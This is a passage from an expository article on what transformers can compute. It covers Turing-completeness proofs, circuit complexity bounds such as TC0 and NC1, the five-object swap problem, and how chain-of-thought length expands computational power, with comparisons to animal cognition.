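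In this construction, each token of the chain of thought records the rule that the machine has just applied, so the transformer can compute a counter's value by counting tokens. For example, to check whether a string has an even number of As, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of As. With six As, the transformer writes the "subtract 2" token three times and accepts, because 6 − 3 × 2 = 0. With five As, the counter goes from 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the transformer rejects the string.

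Counting ignores order, so it cannot identify palindromes, for instance. Jiang and colleagues therefore added information about each earlier token's position relative to the current one. The transformer uses this information to write filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the position of each letter in the input. This takes more than $2^m$ filler tokens for a string of m letters, or over $10^{30}$ for a hundred letters. The theorem still holds because Turing completeness puts no limit on the number of steps.

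In their experiments, they trained small transformers on inputs of up to 100 symbols, for tasks such as recognising prime numbers, and tested them on inputs of up to 300. Accuracy stayed above 99% when the inputs expressed numbers as rows of identical letters. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100% when the transformers had the extra information about positions, but close to zero on the longer inputs when they did not.

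All four proofs allow an unlimited number of steps. The table lists their other assumptions for a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps.

| Proof | What is Turing-complete | Precision | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | One recurrent network | Grows with the amount of tape in use | About 4t updates |
| Pérez and colleagues | A separate transformer for each machine | Grows with the logarithm of t | About t tokens |
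| Qiu and colleagues | One transformer, with a prompt for each program | Grows with the logarithm of t plus the input length | At most about t log t tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | A separate transformer for each counter machine | Grows with the logarithm of the length | No general bound |

The precision in the last row comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They describe the basic idea behind proofs that transformers can simulate a Turing machine as three steps: adding up moves, finding the last visit and reading off the symbol.

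### Universality in existing language models

The networks in these proofs are mathematical constructions, but *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) used an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM. Schuurmans pointed out that a deterministic language model that can take in only a limited amount of text is a finite-state automaton. When he connected Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory that it could read and rewrite, it simulated a universal Turing machine exactly.

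Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, then did without the separate memory. Their model reads a few symbols at the front of a string, writes its output at the back, and moves its window along. This is a *Lag system*, which works like an unlimited queue, so it can match a Turing machine. They found a single system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every input, that made Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system.

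Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and obtained the same result with a Llama 4 model. They also tested untrained networks with random weights. Two auxiliary networks learned a codebook, a way of writing the system's 249 symbols so that the random network gives the right output for every rule, so these untrained networks are universal too. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model's computational power easier to program but does not create it. In their view, a model's failures on reasoning tests cannot be due to an inherent computational limit.

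The result is sound, but the proof only requires the network to give 1,857 correct answers, nearly all of them one symbol long, to two-symbol inputs. A printed list of inputs and answers could replace the network, and the result would still hold. The rest of the computational power comes from the string, which can grow without limit, and from the loop that keeps feeding it back.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, raise a related objection to the whole line of work. A model in use has fixed precision and a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. A proof that lets either grow with the input is about a series of different models. What a fixed model can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that does not fit in the window.

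| What the software does | Memory | Comparable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary | Fixed | Finite-state automaton |
| Slides the window along, dropping one token for each new one | As long as the input | Linear-bounded automaton |
| Slides the window along, but sometimes adds two tokens for each one it drops | Unlimited | Turing machine |

The same model can therefore belong to the bottom class of the hierarchy, the top class or one in between. Cui and colleagues add that if the software can run programs in a language such as Python, the combined system is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

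The question of what counts as one machine also explains why two results seem to conflict. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that fixed precision is enough for Turing completeness if the context window is as long as the memory the task needs. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with limited precision cannot be Turing-complete. The first result lets the window grow from task to task. Lengthening the window while keeping the same weights arguably only adds tape, which does not turn a Turing machine into a different machine. Extra precision is harder to treat as extra tape, because it changes the arithmetic inside the control unit.

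Small changes to the assumptions can greatly change what a transformer can compute. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same general design as Pérez and colleagues, but with softmax attention, the rounded numbers that real computers use and no information about positions. These assumptions put the design in a small part of the lowest class. Such a transformer can check whether a string has exactly five As, but not whether it has more As than Bs. If its output never ends, it eventually repeats the same tokens in a loop.

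### Universal systems with almost no machinery

Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, all at once. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is Turing complete. He found patterns that travel along the row and collide, and arranged them so that the collisions carry out a computation.

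In John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, a live cell on a grid survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Conway and others showed that patterns of cells can serve as wires, logic gates and memory, and in 2000 Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine out of them. Conventional universal machines can be nearly as small. The one that Schuurmans simulated, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods designed, has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 rules.

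Rule 110 is provably in the top class, while no experiment has firmly established that crows are above the lowest, yet hardly anyone would say that Rule 110 has the more sophisticated mind. A system's formal class depends on what it could compute with unlimited memory, unlimited time and a suitable starting arrangement. The class does not reflect the work of producing that arrangement. Cook had to devise an intricate starting row for Rule 110, and the untrained networks needed a codebook that other networks had learned.

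With unlimited paper and time, a person is also in the top class, together with a laptop and Rule 110. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, and anyone patient enough can execute a computer program by hand. No known physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, so no higher class separates people from computers.

Universality also provides a weaker kind of nesting than Morgan's argument requires. His argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty has the lower one ready for use. A universal system can do everything the lower machines can, but only in the sense that a suitable program exists. Rule 110, for example, can check whether a string fits the pattern $(AB)^n$ only if someone has set up its cells to do so.

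### Read-write memory and instructions

There is still a good case that something near the top of the hierarchy matters for minds. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue that a brain needs a memory in which it can store a value, keep it for as long as necessary and retrieve it for a later calculation.

Suppose a bird hides ten pieces of food, each in any of a hundred locations. There are $10^{20}$ possible combinations, and a finite-state automaton would need a separate state for each. With a read-write memory, the bird could store ten locations and use the same procedure for all of them. Scrub jays do seem to store such details. In a 1998 experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, jays that had hidden both worms and peanuts looked first for the worms after four hours. After 124 hours, jays that had learned that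 worms rot looked first for the peanuts.

Gallistel and King's other main example is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight home. To do this, it must add each stretch of its journey to a running total. They doubt that changes in the strength of connections between neurons, the usual theory of learning, could provide such a memory. Other researchers disagree about the mechanism. In 2017, for example, Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb and colleagues proposed a circuit in the bee brain that could keep a running total in its ongoing activity.

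Gallistel and King identify a real difference in how systems are organised, but it is not the boundary of the top class. A system with a read-write memory of limited size is formally still a finite-state device, however much more efficient it is than a list of states. And if they are right about ants, then ants are on the same side of the divide as people, so it cannot explain what is special about people.

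Reprogramming by instruction is a better candidate for that. The macaques that learned to produce mirrored sequences needed tens of thousands of trials, whereas an adult human needs only the instruction "Touch them again in reverse order." The single transformer of Qiu and colleagues is a formal model of this ability, since a new prompt gives it a new task without changing its weights. An animal that could take on new procedures this easily would differ greatly from one that had to learn each by trial and error.

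But universality does not measure this ability. The random networks of Lewandowski and colleagues were in the same class as Llama 4, but nobody could have instructed them in English. Even for Llama 4, the researchers had to find a working prompt by automated trial and error. A useful scale would have to record how much effort it takes to get a system to follow a new procedure, and what language the instructions are in. On that scale, people and current language models would rank far above crows, and Rule 110 would rank near the bottom.

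### Attempts to go above the ceiling

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human thought exceeds what a Turing machine can do, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with rules that a machine can check, has a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose claim that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and conclude that no machine working within such a system can equal the human mind.

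The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave as early as 1960, is that the sentence is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. People may be unable to tell whether a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician is consistent. They can prove that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too.

Siegelmann and Sontag note that, in theory, a recurrent network can compute functions that no Turing machine can if its weights can be arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many digits. The extra power comes from those digits, which can encode an endless list of answers that no program could compute. No one could set or measure such a weight exactly.

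## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

The proofs of Turing completeness assume that a transformer can write as many tokens as a computation needs. A single forward pass is much more restricted, because it has a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Computer scientists usually study this restriction with circuits instead of automata.

### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a 0 or a 1 from its inputs, and the last gate gives the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so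 depth measures how long the circuit takes given enough hardware.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists usually require the family to be *uniform*, meaning that a simple program can produce the circuit for any length. Otherwise the nth circuit could be hard-wired to output whether the nth Turing machine halts, which no program can compute for every n. The circuits' size must also be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as $n^3$. Three circuit classes matter for transformers.

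| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, and NOT | Fixed | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Parity, majority, multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs each, and NOT | Grows with the logarithm of n | Finding whether a nested logical formula is true |

Parity is the question of whether the number of 1s is odd. The obvious shallow circuit has an AND gate for every pattern with an odd number of 1s, but 50 bits have more than 500 trillion such patterns. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser published a proof in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. AC0 circuits cannot compute majority either.

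Majority gates make parity easy to compute. Adding constant inputs turns a majority gate into a test of whether at least k bits are 1. For example, adding two constant 1s to five bits tests for at least two 1s, because two real 1s then make four out of seven. There are exactly three 1s if the test for "at least three" succeeds and the test for "at least four" fails. The circuit runs such a pair of tests for every odd number and joins the results with an OR gate. Its depth is the same for every input length.

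An NC1 circuit can instead compute whether each pair of bits contains an odd number of 1s, then combine the results in pairs the same way until one result remains. A thousand bits take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty.

### Turning layers into gates

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 contains every problem a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve in one pass. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits held at each position grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to store the address of another position, but not a copy of the whole text.

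The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a piece of circuit. A few bits can take only a few values, so a circuit can contain a complete lookup table for any function of them. If a text has $n = 1{,}024$ tokens and each position holds ten bits, a function that compares two positions has 20 bits of input, and its table needs 1,048,576 rows, which is $n^2$. In general, the number of rows is a fixed power of $n$, and the lookup has a depth of 3.

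Adding n numbers is the only operation in a layer that involves the whole text at once. It requires counting, and therefore majority gates, and TC0 circuits can do it at some fixed depth s. A layer then consists of five steps.

| Step in one layer | Method | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score how relevant each position is to each other position | Lookup, for all pairs at once | 3 |
| Add up the scores for each position | Sum | s |
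| Weight the information at each position by its share of the total | Lookup, for all pairs at once | 3 |
| Add up the weighted information | Sum | s |
| Combine the result with what the position already held | Lookup | 3 |

The initial lookup that converts tokens into numbers has depth 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth $3 + (9 + 2s)L$. If s were 5, for example, a 96-layer transformer would become a circuit of depth 1,827. The depth does not depend on the length of the text, so the circuit belongs to TC0.

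The lookup tables would be impossibly large for a real model, which holds thousands of numbers at each position. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) avoids them by using known TC0 circuits for arithmetic on long numbers. The hardest part is adding many numbers of very different sizes. Chiang groups numbers of similar size into blocks and adds each block exactly. At most two block totals can then affect the rounded answer.

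This method shows that a single pass stays within TC0 as long as the number of bits of precision grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The bound also holds with exact fractions for a form of hard attention that averages tied positions. The transformers in the earlier proofs are Turing-complete because they run a new pass for every step of the Turing machine they simulate.

### Attention and precision

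Lower precision and simpler attention reduce what one pass can do. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which can be set beside Chiang's.

| Attention | Precision | Everything one pass can compute is in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, always choosing a single position | Any | AC0 |
| Softmax, or hard with averaging | Fixed | AC0 |
| Softmax, or hard with averaging | Grows with the logarithm of the length | TC0 |
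| Softmax, or hard with averaging | Grows as a power of the length | TC0 |

When attention selects a single position, it doesn't add up information from many positions, so the circuit needs no majority gates. A fixed-precision transformer does add, but rounding limits how high it can count. Ahvonen and colleagues explain that once a sum contains enough copies of a number, adding more doesn't change the rounded total. For example, in one common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 rounds to 2,048.

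Strictly speaking, real models belong in the AC0 rows because their precision is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, but they assume logarithmic precision to reflect that a real model's 16 or 32 bits of precision are few compared with the length of its input, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. The limits in the table are close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the vectors inside the transformer can grow longer with the input, fixed precision is enough to compute everything in AC0, and logarithmic precision is enough for everything in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that evaluates TC0 circuits written into its prompt, so one pass can at least follow instructions in the form of these shallow circuits.

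### Five objects and a sequence of swaps

The standard example of a problem that seems to need more depth is a shell game. Five objects stand in a row, someone repeatedly swaps two of them, and the task is to say where each one ends up.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 3 and 4 | C E D B A |
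| 2 and 5 | C A D B E |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough. Doing the first two swaps in reverse order produces E A C D B instead of B E C D A. A finite-state automaton can easily do the task with one state for each of the 120 possible arrangements, but it reads one swap at a time, so it takes as many steps as there are swaps.

A circuit can combine the swaps faster by working in parallel. The first two swaps together move the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in position 2 to position 1, and the one in position 5 to position 2. Some gates can compute this combined move without any information about the other swaps, while other gates combine the third swap with the fourth, and so on. Each round halves the number of moves, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds, and the problem is in NC1.

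David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also *complete* for NC1, meaning that very simple circuits can translate any NC1 problem into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. If TC0 circuits could solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

The translation represents each condition by a sequence of moves that has no overall effect if the condition is false and shifts all five objects around a cycle if it is true. Let P be the sequence for one condition and Q the sequence for another. The sequence for "both are true" is P, then Q, then P backwards, then Q backwards. If the first condition is false, P does nothing, and Q and its reverse cancel. If the second is false, P and its reverse cancel. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, and with five objects one can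 choose P and Q so that the result is again a cycle through all five. The new sequence can then be used to build the next gate.

*OR* and *NOT* need only small adjustments. Each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of at most $4^d$ moves, as *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) explains. If d is the base-2 logarithm of n, the sequence has at most $n^2$ moves.

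The trick fails with four or fewer objects because repeating it eventually leaves moves that cancel whether or not the conditions are true. TC0 circuits can solve the four-object problem for sequences of any length.

Many tasks contain the five-object problem as a special case. For example, a program with five variables might do nothing but swap their values, two at a time. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) lists evaluating code, following chess moves and tracking the entities in a story as examples of such state tracking. Tracking five identical objects in a video is also NC1-complete, according to *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026).

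### What theorists have proved

The claim that one pass cannot solve the five-object problem at every length depends on an unproved assumption, that TC0 and NC1 are different. The established relations are:

$$\mathrm{AC^0} \subsetneq \mathrm{TC^0} \subseteq \mathrm{NC^1} \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

L contains the problems a Turing machine can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the input length, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. Each class contains the one before it, but only AC0 and TC0 are known to differ. Most theorists believe the others differ too. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P.

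Most of the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal list for a single pass are conditional in the same way. The problems they place beyond a single pass include solving systems of linear equations, planning a sequence of actions, and checking a string against an arbitrary context-free grammar supplied with it. If TC0 turned out to equal P, a single pass might be able to solve the linear equations and check the string against the grammar.

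One item on the list, the *permanent*, no longer needs an assumption. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products formed by taking one number from each row and column. Eric Allender proved in 1999, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, that it lies outside a strictly uniform version of TC0. Their own proof used a looser version, but Chiang's uses the strict one. Allender's and Chiang's results therefore imply that no transformer of the kind Chiang analysed can compute permanents of every size in one pass.

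*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) gives another unconditional limit. It describes a function that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only if it is very wide, meaning that it has long vectors, many attention heads or high precision.

Recent events are a reason to distinguish what has been proved from what is assumed. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false.

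That proof does not affect TC0 and NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's large release earlier that month, and none of them appears to settle whether the two classes differ.

### Why circuits suit transformers better than automata

Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuit complexity a better way to analyse transformers than the Chomsky hierarchy. A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, much like a circuit of fixed depth. The Chomsky hierarchy suits sequential systems such as recurrent networks.

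The two orderings disagree sharply on some of the patterns that researchers have used to compare species.

| Pattern | Place in the Chomsky hierarchy | Circuits it needs |
|---|---|---|
| $A^nB^nC^n$ | Context-sensitive | AC0 |
| $A^nB^n$ | Context-free | AC0 |
| An even number of Bs | Regular | TC0 |
| Five objects return to their original order | Regular | Complete for NC1 |

For any length, at most one string fits $A^nB^nC^n$. For six symbols, that string is AABBCC, so a circuit only has to check that each position holds the right letter and combine the results with one AND gate. The same is true of $A^nB^n$, the grammar that was supposed to mark the limit of what monkeys can learn. No AC0 circuit can check whether the number of Bs is even, although a two-state automaton can.

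Even a small automaton can belong to the last row. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes one with five states arranged in a ring. Reading a 0 moves it to the next state. Reading a 1 cycles it through the first four states, with the fourth leading back to the first, but leaves it in place if it is in the fifth. Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s returns this automaton to its starting state is NC1-complete.

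Logical formulas show the same contrast. Chiang observes that a transformer can check in one pass whether the brackets in a formula such as $(0 \land \lnot 1) \lor (\lnot 0 \land 1)$ match, however deeply they are nested. Deciding whether such a formula is true is complete for NC1, because the value of each part depends on the values of the parts inside it. A stack machine can do both tasks, so the Chomsky hierarchy does not rank one as harder than the other.

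Circuit depth is therefore the more informative measure for a transformer, but it does not obviously rank levels of cognitive sophistication. The boundary between tracking four shuffled objects and tracking five comes from the algebra of permutations. Psychologists would not expect an animal that can follow four shuffled cups to need a higher cognitive ability to follow five.

### How much the bound explains

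The TC0 bound concerns inputs of unlimited length. For texts up to a fixed length, a large enough circuit of small fixed depth can compute any function, so no finite set of tests could show that a system is confined to TC0. The same problem arises with finite-state automata in experiments on crows.

The bound is also looser in practice than it sounds. A transformer could solve the five-object problem by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, with one round per layer. Twenty layers would then handle about a million swaps, and large models have many more layers. If such a model loses track after fifty swaps, the difference between TC0 and NC1 cannot be the reason.

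A transformer can fail at a problem even when it has enough layers to solve it. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on a tree of votes, in which every group of three passes its majority verdict up to the next level. The problem is in NC1, and nobody knows whether it is in TC0. The transformers gave the right final verdict 79.7% of the time with 27 votes at the bottom of the tree and 68.4% of the time with 729. A simple network that was given only the vote totals scored 80.0% and 68.3%, so the transformers had probably learned to count votes and ignore the tree. When Liu and colleagues also rewarded correct answers for the smaller groups within the tree, accuracy became almost perfect for 27 and 81 votes, so the earlier failures on trees of those sizes were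 due to training rather than a lack of layers.

The bound leads Merrill and Sabharwal to speculate that there is a *parallelism tradeoff*, meaning that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. Engineers rely on parallel computation to train very large models, so the limits might be a basic weakness of that approach. They also suggest that shallow computation could be an advantage if it steers training towards useful solutions.

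Language models that fill in a text in no fixed order offer some support. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *LED* that such a model stays within TC0 if it never changes a token after choosing it and takes only a logarithmic number of steps. A model that can keep rewriting its tokens can solve every problem in NC1. But the second proof allows far more steps than the first, so part of the difference may come from the additional serial work.

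### Do such bounds rule out reasoning?

Some critics have concluded from such limits that language models cannot be trusted to reason. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base this argument on the number of operations a model performs instead of its depth. They estimate that a model performs about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, where N is the number of input tokens and d is the length of the model's vectors. The number does not depend on how hard the question is. The small model Llama-3.2-3B always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether explaining renewable energy or solving an equation. If a task takes more operations than the model performs, they argue, the answer must be wrong, or right only by accident. They conclude that models and agents will "unavoidably hallucinate" on such tasks and cannot check one another's work on them.

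The premise is correct for one pass, but a model runs a new pass for every token. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is the task of listing every string of a given length. The number of strings grows exponentially with the length, but so does the number of passes the model runs to write them. Each string also differs from the previous one in a simple way, like successive readings on an odometer. No single pass has to produce the whole list, though the model might run out of time.

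Their example of matrix multiplication fails for a different reason. The schoolbook method takes a million multiplications for two tables of 100 by 100 numbers. But the prompt has to contain both tables, so its length N is at least 20,000 tokens, and $N^2$ is at least 400 million even before multiplying by d. The task is therefore well within their own budget. It is also shallow, since TC0 circuits can compute all the entries of the answer at once. There are also faster methods than the schoolbook one. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an AI-generated proof that about $n^{2.25}$ operations are enough for large tables, compared with $n^3$ for the schoolbook method.

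To support their claim about checking, Sikka and Sikka consider the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing a route with every alternative to confirm that it is the shortest would take around $10^{17}$ comparisons. They allow the checker no shortcuts, but a 1962 method by Michael Held and Richard Karp finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps, and an agent can write a program that uses it. In other cases, checking is much easier than solving. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however long it took to find.

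Sikka and Sikka doubt that writing a chain of thought helps a model, for two reasons. The first is that each step still has the same limited complexity. But a Turing machine's steps are far simpler than a forward pass, and it can carry out any computation by taking enough of them. The second is that models' token budgets are too small for many tasks. This limit is real, but people have it too. Moving 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi takes over a million moves, and someone who explains the method but declines to write out every move has not failed to reason.

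Merrill and Sabharwal state that their theorem does not cover models that read back their own output. The models people now use for difficult problems do this, so the theorem limits each step of their reasoning but not the reasoning as a whole.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a good check on the stronger claims. One of them partly answers the question of how many colours it takes to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, reports that an OpenAI model has now ruled out five, with a proof formalised in Lean.

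The model proved that any colouring with five colours would lead to another one regular enough to analyse with measure theory, the mathematics of areas and volumes. It then proved that no such regular colouring exists. Gasarch had at first assumed that the model had instead searched cleverly for a larger network. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but Gasarch says that using a weaker version to get a result about all colourings is new. The proof seems to count as reasoning in any useful sense of the word.

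Models' weaknesses have not matched the circuit classes well either. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow quotes his 2022 article, which said that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as adding many numbers or multiplying large ones. Both tasks are in TC0, so the class did not rule them out even for a single pass. Fortnow adds that he had not imagined that AI models would be finding proofs themselves less than five years later. The model behind OpenAI's October release still solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, and a limit on single passes cannot be used to predict which ones it would miss.

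## Written reasoning steps and the comparison with fast and slow thinking

A model that writes intermediate tokens can exceed the limits of a single forward pass, because the output of its last layer becomes an input to its first. In the shell game with five objects, for example, a transformer can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement, however long the sequence is.

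Computer scientists have worked out what a transformer gains from writing a given number of tokens, and their results form a scale. Psychologists have long contrasted fast, intuitive thinking with slow, deliberate thinking, and many AI researchers match the first to a single pass through the model and the second to a chain of thought. If this correspondence held, the number of serial steps might measure something close to what Morgan called reason.

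### One token per gate

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, each of which gives the value of one gate. A transformer receives each token with a position encoding, a vector that marks the token's place in the text. Li and colleagues store the circuit in these vectors, so that each one specifies the next gate's type and which earlier values that gate needs. Attention fetches those values, and the rest of the network combines them.

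For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 if its first input is 0 and its second is 1. It applies a NOT gate to the first input, then an AND gate to the result and the second input. Given 0 and 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate. On the next pass it reads that 1 and the second input, and writes 1 for the AND gate. A circuit with a thousand gates in a row would need more tokens but no more layers, since each pass starts from values already written.

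Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four problems, including the five-object shell game. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on that game was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. With a chain, transformers with only a few layers did well. The chain could have helped merely by giving the transformers more to learn from, because it includes the answer to every intermediate step. The researchers therefore trained other transformers to output the same intermediate answers without being able to read them back. On the problems that seem to need serial computation, these transformers always did worse than the ones with a chain, so reading back the answers also helped.

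This construction needs a different transformer for each input length because the position encodings contain the circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses a single transformer for all lengths. The transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine and, as in the earlier construction by Pérez and colleagues, has to find the last time the machine's head visited a given cell.

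A transformer counts by averaging. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20, so the network cannot compare counts directly. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a routine operation that rescales a vector to a standard length. At position 10 they form the vector (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10). Rescaling produces the same vector for a count of 3 at every position. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Equal counts give exactly 1, while counts of 3 and 4 give about 0.997, so hard attention can pick out the exact match.

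### What each number of steps allows

The table shows what a transformer can solve with chains of different lengths, if its precision grows with the logarithm of the length of the text.

| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to n | Every regular language, but nothing above the context-sensitive class |
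| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A chain of logarithmic length adds no computational power because a shallow circuit can test all possible chains at once. An input of 1,024 tokens allows a chain of ten tokens, and if each is a 0 or a 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. A separate part of the circuit checks each chain to see whether the transformer would have written every token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer at its end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of length n, there are about $n^{15.6}$ chains, which is a very large number but still a fixed power of n.

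Li and colleagues proved this for numbers with a fixed decimal point. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser limit, that a transformer with a chain of logarithmic length can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. They also said they knew of no concrete problem that such a short chain would help solve.

A transformer can recognize every regular language with a chain of reasoning steps as long as the input, since it can write down the automaton's state after each symbol. A chain of this length also limits the transformer to context-sensitive languages, because the text serves as a tape whose length is proportional to the input.

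Nobody knows whether such a chain is enough for every context-free language. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if it were, a Turing machine could parse all of these languages in roughly $n^2$ steps. The best general method uses matrix multiplication and takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps, even with the faster multiplication method from 2026. Yet a single pass can recognise $A^nB^nC^n$, which lies above the context-free class, so the chain length a language needs does not follow the order of the Chomsky hierarchy.

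With chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These include solving linear equations and checking a string against an arbitrary grammar, which are both probably beyond a single pass. The result was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that chains of this length may be impractical. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a chain of $n^3$ steps takes a billion passes.

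Until recently, researchers could not show that slightly more writing always helps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does once the chain is at least as long as the input. If CoT(r) stands for the problems a transformer can solve with about r steps, then for any ε above zero:

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

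Some problems therefore need more than $n$ steps but no more than about $n^{1.01}$. Earlier results could separate only step budgets very far apart, such as $n$ and $n^9$. They relied on comparisons between transformers and Turing machines, and each comparison lost precision because every new token can attend to all earlier ones.

Le and colleagues close the gap by padding the input. Suppose a transformer could solve in $n$ steps every problem that it can solve in $n^{1.01}$. Given a problem that it can solve in $n^{1.02}$ steps, we can add enough meaningless symbols to the input that $n^{1.02}$ is only the 1.01th power of the new length. By assumption, the transformer could then solve the padded problem in as many steps as the new length, which is about $n^{1.01}$. It can write the padding itself, so it could also solve the original problem in about $n^{1.01}$ steps. Repeating the argument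 would show that $n$ steps are enough for any problem it can solve in $n^9$, which contradicts the earlier result.

This proof needs no unproved assumption, unlike the claim that TC0 and NC1 differ. Once chains are at least as long as the input, the scale's ordering is therefore better established than that of most such scales. A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, and raising it to even the 1.01th power provably makes more problems solvable. But the scale ranks budgets rather than models, so the same model moves up it when a user allows a longer answer.

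### Tasks that need a long chain

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how short a chain of thought can be for particular tasks. It assumes the simplest form of hard attention, in which each attention head attends to only one position.

| Task | The chain must grow at least as fast as | Shortest known chain grows as |
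|---|---|---|
| Whether N bits contain an odd number of 1s | N | N |
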